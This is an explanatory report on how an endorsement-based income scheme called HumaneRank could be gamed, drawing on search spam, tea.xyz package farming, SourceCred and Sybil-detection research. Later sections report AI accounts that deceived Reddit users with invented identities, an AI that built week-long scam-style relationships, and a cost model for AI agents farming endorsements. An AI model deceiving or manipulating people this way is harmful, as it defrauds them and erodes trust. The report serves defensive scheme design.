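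In 2012, Google automated more of this work with Penguin, a system for combating link spam. Penguin became part of Google's core systems in 2016, according to the company's guide to its ranking systems. Google introduced SpamBrain, a machine-learning spam detector, in 2018, and in 2022 began using it to find sites that buy or sell links.

Another problem was content farms, large websites full of useless articles written to attract searchers and show them ads. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of interview notes from the antitrust case against Google, cites them as an example of why Google needed new signals. At the time, Google judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Another exhibit in the case, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), adds that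 content farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands on each topic. Kim started Google's page quality team in response, around 2008. AI has since made articles much cheaper to produce, and Kim says it has made the quality problem worse.

### How much links count now

PageRank is still part of Google's core ranking systems, according to the company's guide. Nayak says Google uses over 100 raw signals, and that PageRank is one factor in its measure of page quality. Kim describes it as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source", which sounds more like TrustRank than the original formula. Google also uses links to help decide what a page is about, along with the words on the page and how long people stay there after clicking on a result.

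Google doesn't publish the weights of these signals. Google's Gary Illyes said links had not been among the three most important ranking factors for some time, according to Search Engine Land's *Links are not a top 3 Google Search ranking factor* (September 2023). Google has an interest in saying this because it makes buying links seem pointless, but the court evidence is consistent with his claim. The judge found in September 2025 that most of the quality signal comes from the page itself and that PageRank is only one component, according to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*.

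Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three spam policies, two of which describe problems that an income scheme would share. One is against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. In late 2026, the examples in Google's policies included using generative AI to produce pages without adding value and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The policies also banned using automated programs to create links to one's own site and trying to manipulate the AI-written answers that now appear in search results.

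These policies allow AI-written text, depending mainly on its purpose. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025) shows a shift in this direction, with Google redefining spam as a set of techniques rather than a type of content. HumaneRank would need a similar test, since someone may well ask an AI assistant to write a sincere endorsement. But purpose is harder to judge from an endorsement than from a website with 10,000 pages about payday loans.

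"Expired domain abuse" means buying a lapsed web address for the reputation it has built up, for example to put casino content on a former elementary school's site. In an income scheme, the equivalent would be buying the accounts of people who have died or lost interest. The new owner would keep collecting income from the endorsements those accounts had received until the endorsers noticed, and few people check each month on everyone they endorse.

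### Why spam did not ruin search

The history of search gives some support to HumaneRank. Google has remained useful for more than 25 years, although anyone can create pages and links cheaply and a high rank can be worth a lot of money. Large numbers of fake endorsements therefore don't necessarily make a ranking worthless. One of the oldest defences, starting from sources known to be good, is apparently still in use, which is also encouraging.

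A search engine has an easier task, though. It needs ten good results, and spam in the next million does little harm because nobody will look at them. An income scheme pays every account, so the spam that AltaVista's users never saw in 2003 would still have earned money.

Google could also rely less on links as they became less informative. In company slides from 2016, which Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces, Google admitted that it barely understood documents and instead watched how people reacted to them. It could observe those reactions in a billion searches a day. Nayak warns that clicks are easy to manipulate too, so Google doesn't simply predict them.

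HumaneRank could add signals of its own, such as whether people who endorse each other have met or worked together. It would then have to monitor people's lives in some detail, and AI agents could fake much of the evidence, including messages, meetings and joint projects. The more weight it gave to such signals, the less people's pay would depend on what their peers think of them. Google's success shows that links can be useful as one signal among a hundred. The best evidence about links alone is the 2003 sample, in which spam sites received about a sixth of all PageRank.

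### Ranking websites and paying people

Google keeps the details of its ranking secret so that spammers can't work out what to fake. Kim says the quality score would be easy to reverse engineer because it is largely fixed for each site, and Nayak says a few hundred searches and their results would be enough to approximate some signals. Both were speaking in a case about whether Google should have to share data with competitors, which gave them reason to stress this risk. The risk would be greater in HumaneRank, which would tell every account the exact value of its endorsements each month. An operator with 1,000 accounts could give each a slightly different pattern of endorsements and see which ones the scheme discounted.

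Keeping its rules secret would therefore protect an income scheme less well than secrecy protects Google, and would be harder to justify. People who depend on a payment will want to know how the scheme calculated it, and voters will want to know where $1 billion a month is going. But if the rules were published, people running AI agents wouldn't have to experiment to work them out.

Google can also change its rules whenever it likes. It drops signals that have stopped working, and it warned website owners that its March 2024 update could take a month and make rankings fluctuate more than usual. Similar fluctuations in an income scheme could leave people unable to pay their rent. The scheme could announce changes well in advance, but operators would use the time to adapt.

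It could also pay everyone their average entitlement over the last 12 months. This would give investigators time to find fraud before it had paid out most of the money. But someone whose entitlement rose from $150 to $1,000 would receive only $221 in the first month and would wait a year for the full amount.

Google doesn't owe any site a ranking. Its guidance, quoted by Spokes.wiki, says that meeting every requirement "doesn't mean that Google will crawl, index, or serve" a page. Its spam policies also allow it to act against practices that aren't listed. A public scheme could hardly tell people that they might not be paid even if they followed all the rules.

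Even Google is losing some of this freedom in Europe, because rankings affect people's income. The third policy of March 2024 concerned "site reputation abuse", which means placing outside content on a trusted site so that it ranks better than it would elsewhere. News publishers complained that Google was penalising sponsored sections and product reviews that they relied on for revenue. A penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*).

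In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's anti-spam policy treated publishers fairly, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025). Google could have faced a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. In a separate case, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (European Commission, 2026) found that Google had broken the same law by favouring its own services in search results.

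Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that, from 30 August, its reviewers' penalties under this policy would no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area. The same page can therefore now rank differently in Paris and New York. In the European Economic Area, Google may instead treat the section as a separate site that has to earn its own rank over time. Website owners can ask Google to reconsider, and some can take the dispute to mediation. Google has also promised European sites quick answers with more detailed reasons, and has published worked examples of what it would and would not penalise.

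HumaneRank could borrow the approach of separating suspect content instead of punishing the whole site. It could set aside a suspect group of endorsements and pay the person based on the others. Many people would still have grounds for appeal. If the scheme wrongly discounted the endorsements of 1% of its members each month, 10,000 people would lose money. Reviewing each case for two hours would take about 125 full-time staff, which a $1 billion fund could easily afford.

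Reviewers of endorsements, however, would struggle to find evidence to check. Google's staff can check who wrote an article, whether it matches the rest of the site, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Someone appealing over an endorsement can only say that her friend meant it, and a member of an endorsement ring would say the same.

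## Projects that paid people by their place in a graph

Unlike search engines, a few projects have paid people directly according to a score like PageRank. One of them, tea.xyz, attracted hundreds of thousands of junk entries, while another, SourceCred, paid out real money with little reported cheating.

### How tea scored software

tea.xyz, or tea for short, set out to pay the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Programmers publish such software as packages in public registries, the largest of which is npm, for the JavaScript language. Most packages need other packages in order to work. The registries record these dependencies, so they contain a ready-made graph that nobody built to divide money.

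In *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create*, Howell, Borrel and colleagues describe teaRank, a score that builds on PageRank and treats each dependency as an endorsement. If a payroll program needs a package that handles dates, the date package gains score and passes some of it to the packages it needs. Howell and his colleagues hoped to reward essential but obscure software, which donors tend to overlook. Max Howell, tea's co-founder, had created the popular tool Homebrew and earned nothing from it, according to *What happened to tea* (2026).

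To get paid, a package's owner registers it with tea and adds a tea.yaml file containing a cryptocurrency wallet address. Tea then distributes its own tokens every day in proportion to teaRank.

A programmer who depends on a bad package may end up with a broken program, so a dependency seems more trustworthy than a web link, but only if somebody uses the program. Anyone can publish an empty package for free and declare a dependency in it with one line.

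Tea has not published the exact formula. *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) reports from Tea's documentation that the score depends mostly on how many packages need a given package, directly or through others, and that the scale is logarithmic. Such a scale could greatly help spammers. If the score were the base-10 logarithm of the number of dependents, a package with a million dependents would score 6 and one with a thousand would score 3. Two junk packages with a thousand junk dependents each would then together earn as much as the package with a million.

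The documentation also describes two defences. The first is to limit the fraction of a package's score that passes to its dependencies, and to divide that fraction equally among them. PageRank's damping factor does the same. This limit restricts how much score one popular package can pass on, but it doesn't stop a spammer who publishes thousands of new packages if each starts with some score. The second is to monitor changes in the width and depth of the tree of packages that depend on a registered one. Wyss and colleagues point out that a spammer could get around this by adding packages at a natural-looking pace.

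### Junk that depends on junk

In February 2024 tea opened a trial version, in which people earned points they hoped to exchange for tokens. Some immediately tried to claim projects they didn't own by asking the owners to accept a tea.yaml file, and others published junk.

Phylum's *Digital Detritus* traces one of these campaigns. The campaign's operator cloned a handful of existing packages, gave the copies random names and published them through many accounts. One copy, far-web3-neck, had 7,721 dependents. Spammers also published unregistered packages whose only purpose was to depend on the ones registered with tea. At the peak, npm received more than seven times its usual number of new packages a day.

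In April 2024, Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens* reported that a single developer had published 13,995 packages, each depending on several of his others. These were most of the roughly 15,000 packages in the count that later reports attribute to Sonatype. He said he had hoped to make something useful and get it to the top of search results.

Wyss and colleagues measured the spam across npm in March 2025, using a copy of the registry with about 3.9 million packages. They found 50,953 packages registered with tea and classified 98.6% of them as likely spam. They counted 207,101 likely spam packages from 5,442 accounts when they included the packages that supported the registered spam. Most belonged to groups of accounts that used each other's packages as dependencies. One group had 157 accounts and 38,064 packages.

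They classified a package as likely spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had at most 350 downloads a week, and either contained a tea.yaml file or depended on other spam. A beginner who registered her first real package in 2024 would probably meet all three conditions, so the 98.6% may be a little high, but it is unlikely to be far off. Fewer than 3% of the suspected spam packages had a unique arrangement of files, compared with 74% of the others. Only 30 accounts had published packages of both kinds.

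Phylum estimated that 613,000 to 667,000 of the 890,000 packages published on npm over six months in 2024 were tea spam, according to DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam*. That is about three times as many as Wyss and colleagues found in the whole registry, though Phylum may have used a looser definition of spam.

In November 2025, Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, published *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, which described one of the largest floods of packages in the history of open-source registries. AWS called the method self-replicating, and some news coverage called it a worm.

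Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, explains that the packages contained a "poorly written spam publishing script" that someone had to start by hand. The script picked a random name, edited the package's description, published the package, and repeated these steps in an endless loop. It could not spread to other people's computers. According to OpenSourceMalware's *IndonesianFoods Worm Publishes 86,000+ Malicious NPM Packages*, it published a new package every seven seconds. At that speed, one copy running continuously would need about 12 days to publish 150,000 packages.

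None of this required AI, but AI could make the junk packages harder for investigators to find. AWS looked for cloned code, predictable names and circular dependencies, while Wyss and colleagues relied mainly on dates and download counts. An AI agent could write different working code for every package, choose sensible names and add updates over several months. It could also download the packages, though faking thousands of regular users would take more effort than running a script.

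### What tea changed

Howell was furious about the first wave of spam and promised to make automated spamming harder, according to Socket's *tea.xyz spam plagues npm and RubyGems package registries*. Tea's biggest change was adding identity checks. The first trial had produced 385 million wallets, many of them belonging to bots, according to the company press release *tea token furthers its availability on Coinlist* (HackerNoon). In the next trial, 177,000 addresses passed an identity check. Tea estimated its total number of real users at just over a million.

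These checks did not address the main weakness, which was that tea checked people but scored packages, and one real person can publish 5,000 packages. Another wave of spam arrived in November 2025, after the checks had begun. HumaneRank would do better because it scores people, so each verified person would have only one account that others could endorse. If it also paid for things people produce, such as articles or good deeds recorded online, it would have the same problem as tea.

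Real programmers could also depend on each other's useless packages. A forum post, *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, argues that nothing in the graph can distinguish such a group from honest collaborators. A ring of packages leaves a visible loop, but the group can avoid this by arranging its packages in layers, like real software. The post supports this with a simulation and with a model trained on a jury's judgments of software projects. Using only the graph, the model was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This evidence is weak, since predicting a jury's opinion is a different task from detecting collusion. The argument is still convincing, because the group can copy any pattern of dependencies that honest programmers produce.

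The post proposes paying contributors only after people outside the group use their work. Contributors would put up past contributions, instead of money, as a deposit and get it back when outsiders used what they had made. Honest teams would lose nothing in the end, while a group that made only junk would lose its deposits. According to the post, the hard part is finding a measure of outside use that the group can't fake. Downloads are an obvious candidate for software, but Howell and colleagues had rejected payment by installation partly because people could buy installations. It is even less clear what outside use would mean for a person whose neighbours endorse her for being kind.

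After the November 2025 wave, tea halted rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. *What happened to tea* reports only five changes to tea's main public code over the next three months and none after that, apart from work on copies of other projects' software. There is little sign that anyone implemented the new rules.

The plan tea published before its launch relied on a different kind of evidence. Tea Association's *Token Transparency Filing*, from May 2026, reserved 15% of all tokens for maintainers who could prove past work with the cryptographic keys they use to sign it. Another 5% would go to users and developers from the trials, after identity checks and an analysis meant to find people with several accounts. Years of signed work are harder to fake than a new package, but relying on them favours existing contributors, and a national income scheme could not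 ask everyone for a comparable record.

### What the farmers earned

The farmers seem to have earned almost nothing, at least until tea launched its currency in June 2026. The developer with 13,995 packages told Sonatype that he had received no rewards. Tea tokens had no value at the time, as CSO Online pointed out in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Security Researchers Spot 150,000 Function-less npm Packages in Automated 'Token Farming' Scheme*. OpenSourceMalware says the farming paid, but the proof it cites is a package whose description listed its earnings in those tokens. The farmers were betting that they could convert their earnings later.

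Tea's tokens lost 75% of their price in the first hour of official trading. A week later they cost about $0.00007, down from $0.0005 in a public sale in September 2025. Some people who had passed the identity check were complaining that tea had ruled them ineligible for free tokens, and tea had not said whether or when it would distribute those tokens.

Tea had set aside 4% of its 100 billion tokens for ordinary users of the trials. About a month after the launch, CoinGecko's *Tea Protocol* listed a price of about $0.000034, which made the allocation worth roughly $136,000, or 77 cents for each of the 177,000 verified addresses if split equally. Tea planned to divide it by points and activity, so a successful farmer might get more, but probably not enough to reward two years of work.

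People produced hundreds of thousands of junk packages for a payment that most of them may never receive. HumaneRank would offer a much surer reward, because any account that passed its checks would collect its restart share in cash.

The registries, which had never agreed to take part, had to clean up. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, limited how quickly people could publish and blocked the accounts responsible. The real maintainers were paid in the same nearly worthless token as the farmers.

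### SourceCred

SourceCred scored people's contributions to online communities. Its graph contained people and the things they made, such as forum posts, replies and code. Arrows connected a post to its author, to the posts it cited and to the people who liked it. A version of PageRank calculated each person's score, called Cred, and the community periodically paid its members in a currency called Grain according to their Cred.

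Each community using SourceCred chose weights for the different kinds of contribution and connection, and these weights also determined where score entered the graph. Score entered through contributions rather than through a restart share for every account, so SourceCred had no basic income. Suppose a forum gives each like a weight of four and posts no weight of their own. A post with ten likes then brings 40 units of score into the graph, most of which might go to its author and some to an earlier post that it cites. Posts without likes bring in nothing, no matter how many there are. But a thousand fake accounts could bring in score by liking each other's posts, unless the community ignored likes from strangers.

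A community could base payments on recent scores or on everything a person had ever contributed. Under the second method, someone who had earned 10% of all Cred but received only 4% of the money would get extra until the two shares matched. If members discovered that someone had inflated his score, the same method let them lower it and pay him less until the overpayment had evened out. This correction depends on the person staying, and someone running a fake account can abandon the account.

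One member of the project reported that it had distributed about $700,000 in roughly a year without serious gaming. This report is encouraging because people had real money to gain, unlike tea's farmers. But it is a member's own assessment, and subtle gaming among friends is easy to miss. MakerDAO also ran a small pilot, and *MeritRank* later used MakerDAO's forum data for testing.

A person also had to activate each account before it could receive Grain. An operator with 1,000 fake accounts would therefore have had to get them past people who knew the community. This manual step may have prevented as much fraud as the formula did.

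SourceCred has since wound down. That doesn't necessarily mean the scores failed, because the project's formula only divided money and it relied on outside sponsors to provide it, particularly the technology company Protocol Labs. HumaneRank would also need outside money, on a much larger scale, and taxpayers asked for $12 billion a year would want better evidence that the scores were fair than one member's report.

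### Charging people to take part

Stacker News, a forum mainly about Bitcoin, charges users a small fee to post. Users upvote posts by sending tiny amounts of bitcoin, and the site pays rewards out of some of its income. It has also given each user a trust score that starts from a few seed accounts. Users gain trust by upvoting content that trusted users also like. How much they spend on an upvote doesn't affect their trust, so a rich user can't simply buy it.

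The fees make mass posting expensive, which nothing in tea did. If each of tea's junk packages had cost ten cents to publish, the 150,000 in the Amazon report would have cost $15,000. But a fee deters only people who expect to earn less than they pay. In HumaneRank, a fake account receiving $150 a month in restart shares could afford a fee that would seriously burden a real person with the same income.

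AI agents could also exploit the trust score. An agent can gain trust without producing anything good, by predicting what the seeds and their followers will upvote, and language models are probably quite good at that. Stacker News has changed its reward rules over time, so its history is not a test of one fixed formula.

### Vouching for contributors

In 2026 some open-source projects responded to large amounts of AI-written code by using endorsements to decide who may contribute. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built a tool for this called Vouch. A project keeps a public list of people its trusted members have vouched for, and can automatically close submissions from anybody else. It can also denounce people who behave badly. Projects can use each other's lists, so a person's good reputation in one project can help them when they are new to another.

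In Vouch, as in Advogato, someone is either on the list or not. A trusted person makes each decision, and Vouch doesn't calculate a PageRank. This suits a project in which a few maintainers already read the submissions. They can ask a newcomer to explain what he wants to change, and remove him if he is a nuisance. Members who vouch for a friend who writes bad code will have to read that code, which gives them a reason to be honest that HumaneRank would lack.

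Sharing lists makes the system more convenient but also spreads mistakes. If 50 projects trust one project's list, an operator who fools one of that project's members gets into all 51. An attacker can gain a lot from being admitted. Before these lists existed, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. He became a maintainer and in 2024 added a secret way to break into computers that used it. He would have had no trouble getting vouched for. AI agents could make such a long effort easier, because one operator could have them build good track records for hundreds of accounts at once.

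### Why it is hard to explain the difference

Several differences could explain why tea attracted so much more abuse than SourceCred:

| | tea | SourceCred |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Anyone could publish and register packages | A person activated each account before payment |
| Reward | Tokens without a market price until June 2026 | About $700,000 in roughly a year |
| Human review | Mostly after the spam had appeared | Members chose the weights and saw the results |
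| Relationships | Mostly strangers | Members of the same communities |

The size of the reward can't fully explain this, since the project that paid real money had less trouble. But tea's farmers may have expected large payouts. The public sale valued all the tokens at a total of $50 million, and nobody knew in 2024 how little they would be worth.

The other three differences all favour the same outcome, so two cases can't show which of them mattered. In a small community, people know each other, notice strange behaviour and can easily review new accounts. The comparison can't show whether SourceCred would have coped if it had opened its payments to everyone but kept its moderators. SourceCred also did most of its work before AI agents became cheap and capable, and it may have been too obscure to attract professional fraudsters.

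Tea offers a slightly better comparison because it applied the same score and rewards to several registries. In early 2024 Phylum counted 13,375 registered packages on npm, 301 on RubyGems, 238 on PyPI (for Python) and 141 on crates.io (for Rust). Something other than the reward must explain most of that gap. Perhaps publishing on npm was easier, or the first farmers happened to know JavaScript and others copied their scripts. Spammers may also prefer the largest registry.

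A proper test would vary one thing at a time. A funder could recruit 40 similar online communities, use the same formula in each, and randomly choose which ones pay $10 a month per member and which pay $200. Half the communities at each payment level could require an existing member to approve new accounts. The funder could then hire people to attack all 40 with AI agents, since real fraudsters might not bother with such a small experiment. With 100 members per community and an average payment of $105 a month per member, a year of payments would cost about $5 million, which is less than half a day of HumaneRank payments in the running example.

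## How easily AI-run accounts win endorsements from real people

Ranking accounts from trusted seeds protects a payment scheme only if genuine people rarely endorse fakes. In the running example, if one average person gives a tenth of their endorsement to a closed group of fakes with no restart shares, the group collects $567 a month. Nobody has tested modern AI agents against a large endorsement scheme that pays cash, but researchers have measured how readily people befriend automated accounts, reward them for a good argument, and do what they ask after a week of conversation.

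### Friend requests on Facebook

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks and reported the results in *The Socialbot Network* (2011). The software was crude. It gave each account an attractive profile, posted random quotations from a website, and sent about 25 friend requests a day. The accounts first befriended each other so that they would not look friendless, and later cut those links.

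They first approached 5,053 people picked at random, and 976 of them (19.3%) accepted. Female profiles did somewhat better than male ones. The accounts then approached 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 54.6% accepted. The more mutual friends an account had with someone, the likelier that person was to accept, with rates reaching 80%. (The paper's total of 3,055 acceptances is 158 more than these two phases add up to.)

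Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts after users reported them as spam, and all 20 had female profiles. In a pilot, it had blocked 14 of 15 accounts that posted nothing and had not befriended each other. Posting a few random quotations and befriending each other was apparently enough to keep most of the 102 accounts from being blocked.

The effect of mutual friends weakens an endorsement scheme because each real person who endorses an AI-run account makes the next endorsement easier to win. Keeping endorsements confidential would help a little, since someone the account approached could not look up which of her friends had endorsed it. But the AI agent could tell her in conversation.

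But accepting a friend request is a much smaller favour than giving someone a tenth of an endorsement. A Facebook user can add a friend without taking anything from the others. If an average person in the running example endorses ten people equally and then adds an eleventh, each of the first ten gets $77 a month from her instead of $85. Some people would hesitate to do that for a stranger, so the Facebook rates are probably far too high to use as estimates for endorsements.

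### Why fakes were easy to find on one network and hard on another

Two studies of fakes that real fraudsters had created seem to disagree about whether an endorsement graph can expose them.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. It compared 1,000 known fake accounts with 1,000 ordinary ones. People accepted 26% of the fake accounts' friend requests and 79% of the ordinary accounts', so most people could tell something was wrong. The fake accounts made up for this by sending far more requests.

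Yang and colleagues then looked at the friendships of about 660,000 fakes that Renren had banned. Most of them, 70% or 80% (the paper gives both figures), had no link to any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users, or about 155 real friends each. These findings contradict the assumption behind graph-based defences, that fakes have many links to each other and few to real people. The links between fakes seemed to be accidental. Fraudsters used cheap software to find popular users, and some of those users were other people's fakes.

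Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, had much better results on Tuenti, a Spanish network with 11 million users. Their method, SybilRank, starts trust at seed accounts and spreads it along friendships for a limited number of steps, stopping before it has time to cross the few links that lead to fakes. It then ranks accounts from most to least trust per friend. The researchers chose the seeds by inspecting four accounts in each of 595 communities and keeping those that looked genuine.

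Nearly all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest on the social network Tuenti were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. When Tuenti's staff relied on users' reports, only about 5% of the accounts they checked were fake. SybilRank let them find 180,000 fakes in an estimated 570 hours of checking instead of 10,300.

This is partly because anyone could open an account on Renren, but a new Tuenti user needed an invitation, so every fake account there started with a link to its inviter. Fakes on Tuenti also formed dense connections with each other, which SybilRank is good at detecting.

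The studies also measured different things. Yang and colleagues examined whom fakes that Renren had already caught had befriended. Cao and colleagues counted the fakes at the bottom of a ranking, which doesn't show how many ranked higher. Above the lowest 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. They attribute this drop to fakes with many real friends, which SybilRank could not distinguish from genuine users. They had an estimate of how many fakes SybilRank missed but could not publish it because it was confidential.

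The fakes that SybilRank misses matter most to a payment scheme. If restart shares go only to seeds, a fake that hardly anyone endorses earns almost nothing even if it is never caught, so SybilRank would mainly catch the fakes that earn least. It would be more useful if every account received a basic income. In the running example, removing 180,000 unendorsed fakes would then save $27 million a month.

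Later detectors were designed to catch fake accounts that have real friends. Attackers can befriend many real users with simple tricks, so *Íntegro* (2017) predicts which users are likely to fall for them and gives less weight to those users' links. Boshmaf (2016) reports that this made detection at Tuenti up to ten times as precise as SybilRank's. But in HumaneRank, the same adjustment would reduce the pay of anyone whom trusting people endorse. For example, a volunteer who visits lonely pensioners would earn less because fraudsters find pensioners easy to fool.

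*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method for detecting new fake accounts on Facebook, based on whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. It works well after only a few requests. The method would be hard to use in HumaneRank because an agent could ask for endorsements by email or chat, and HumaneRank would have no record of the refusals.

### Winning arguments on Reddit

These studies predate language models that can hold a convincing conversation. The best-known field test since then took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". A delta is more like an endorsement than a friend request is, because it publicly rewards something the account has written.

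Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on the forum. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content. The account usually waited about 15 minutes before posting.

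The team tried three versions, and compared the share of replies that won a delta with the share for ordinary users:

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that had guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

Guessing personal details made almost no difference, so an operator might not need to research each target.

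These percentages exclude deleted posts, leaving 478 of the original 1,061. If people who felt annoyed or embarrassed were more likely to delete their posts, the exclusion could have changed the rates. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7%. That rate counts every comment, while the human 3% counts only direct replies to the original post, so the two are not strictly comparable either. Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that some of the posters the AI persuaded may have been bots themselves.

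The AI accounts probably did at least as well as typical users. But people visit this forum to hear counterarguments, and they give up nothing by awarding a delta, so the experiment can't show how often they would have given the writer money, or even a lasting endorsement.

According to the team, no user ever suggested that an AI had written the comments, but Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts by the time the moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. That is a higher proportion than Facebook managed in 2011, although a payment scheme would need to find such accounts before paying them.

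The accounts often invented a life story to support their arguments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators later released, and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such stories would help AI accounts even more in HumaneRank, where people endorse a person rather than an argument.

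AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' objections, which began with the lack of consent. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators would have refused permission if the team had asked. They also objected to the profiling and the fabricated identities. The approved plan called for arguments about values, but the team switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. The team also falsely told the models that the users had consented.

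The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication. It called the risks minimal and the insights important, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit then announced legal demands and the researchers decided not to publish. Outsiders can read the comments but can't check the 18% figure, because the archive doesn't show which version of the AI wrote each comment.

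Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, pointed out that the experiment could also harm the forum by making users wonder whether they were talking to bots. HumaneRank would have a similar problem. If people responded to AI accounts by endorsing only people they had met in person, less money would go to fraud, but a disabled writer whose friends are all online would lose her income.

### Relationships that last for weeks

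Winning an endorsement that pays every month probably requires something closer to a friendship than winning a delta, which may take only a single good argument. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI can build that kind of relationship. They asked volunteers to message two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day each, for a week. The volunteers didn't know that one of the strangers was an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on romance scams, though the conversations stayed platonic.

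The AI waited before replying, made small typing mistakes, remembered earlier conversations and messaged volunteers who had been silent for a while. On the seventh day, the AI and the human partner each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished the study, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages.

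The sample is small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had only six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a real operator first has to get strangers to reply.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams. All 34 who were asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate and draft messages. None reported an AI handling the whole relationship. The main obstacle was cost, because the gangs could still get trafficked people to do the work more cheaply.

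These scammers drop targets who have no money, since weeks of conversation with them would be wasted. An operator in HumaneRank would not need to be so selective, because everyone has an endorsement to give, and people who would never send money to an online friend might well click a button to endorse one.

An assistant that people already use for other things could also try to influence them without being asked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, designed a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

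The eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts equaled about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The hints failed largely because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of participants with the persuasive version never saw basic income mentioned.

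This suggests that an operator seeking endorsements should have the agent ask outright rather than waste time hinting. The hard part is then getting enough people into conversations where the request seems reasonable.

Groups of AI personas could make that easier. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of agents that coordinate, join communities and create a false impression of consensus. In HumaneRank, one persona could introduce another or praise its good works, much as mutual friends helped the Facebook accounts. So far this is mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components exist but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

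### When the attack pays

None of these studies measured what it costs an AI to win and keep one person's trust, but we can still work out how low that cost would have to be.

By the earlier formula for closed groups, a fraction *f* of the endorsement of someone with payment *m* brings the fakes *V* = *dfm*/(1 − *d*) a month. The operator has to pay for failures as well as successes. If courting one person costs *c* and a fraction *s* of those courted end up endorsing him, each success costs *c*/*s*. Keeping an endorsement then costs *u* a month, and it lasts for *T* months before the person withdraws it or the scheme finds the fakes. The attack pays if

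$$T\,(V-u) > \frac{c}{s}$$

For a rough estimate of *c* and *u*, suppose an agent sends 40 short messages a day and rereads 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of background and earlier conversation before each one. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, this costs about 50 cents a day, or $15 a month. Suppose the agent talks to everyone for a month before asking for an endorsement, and continues at the same rate with those who agree. The table shows how many of the people asked would have to agree for the operator to break even.

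| *d* | A tenth of an endorsement adds, for an honest person | It adds, for a closed group of fakes | Break-even if it lasts 1 month | Break-even if it lasts 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | $85 | $567 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 441 |
| 0.6 | $60 | $150 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 108 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $100 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 68 |
| 0.3 | $30 | $43 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 22 |

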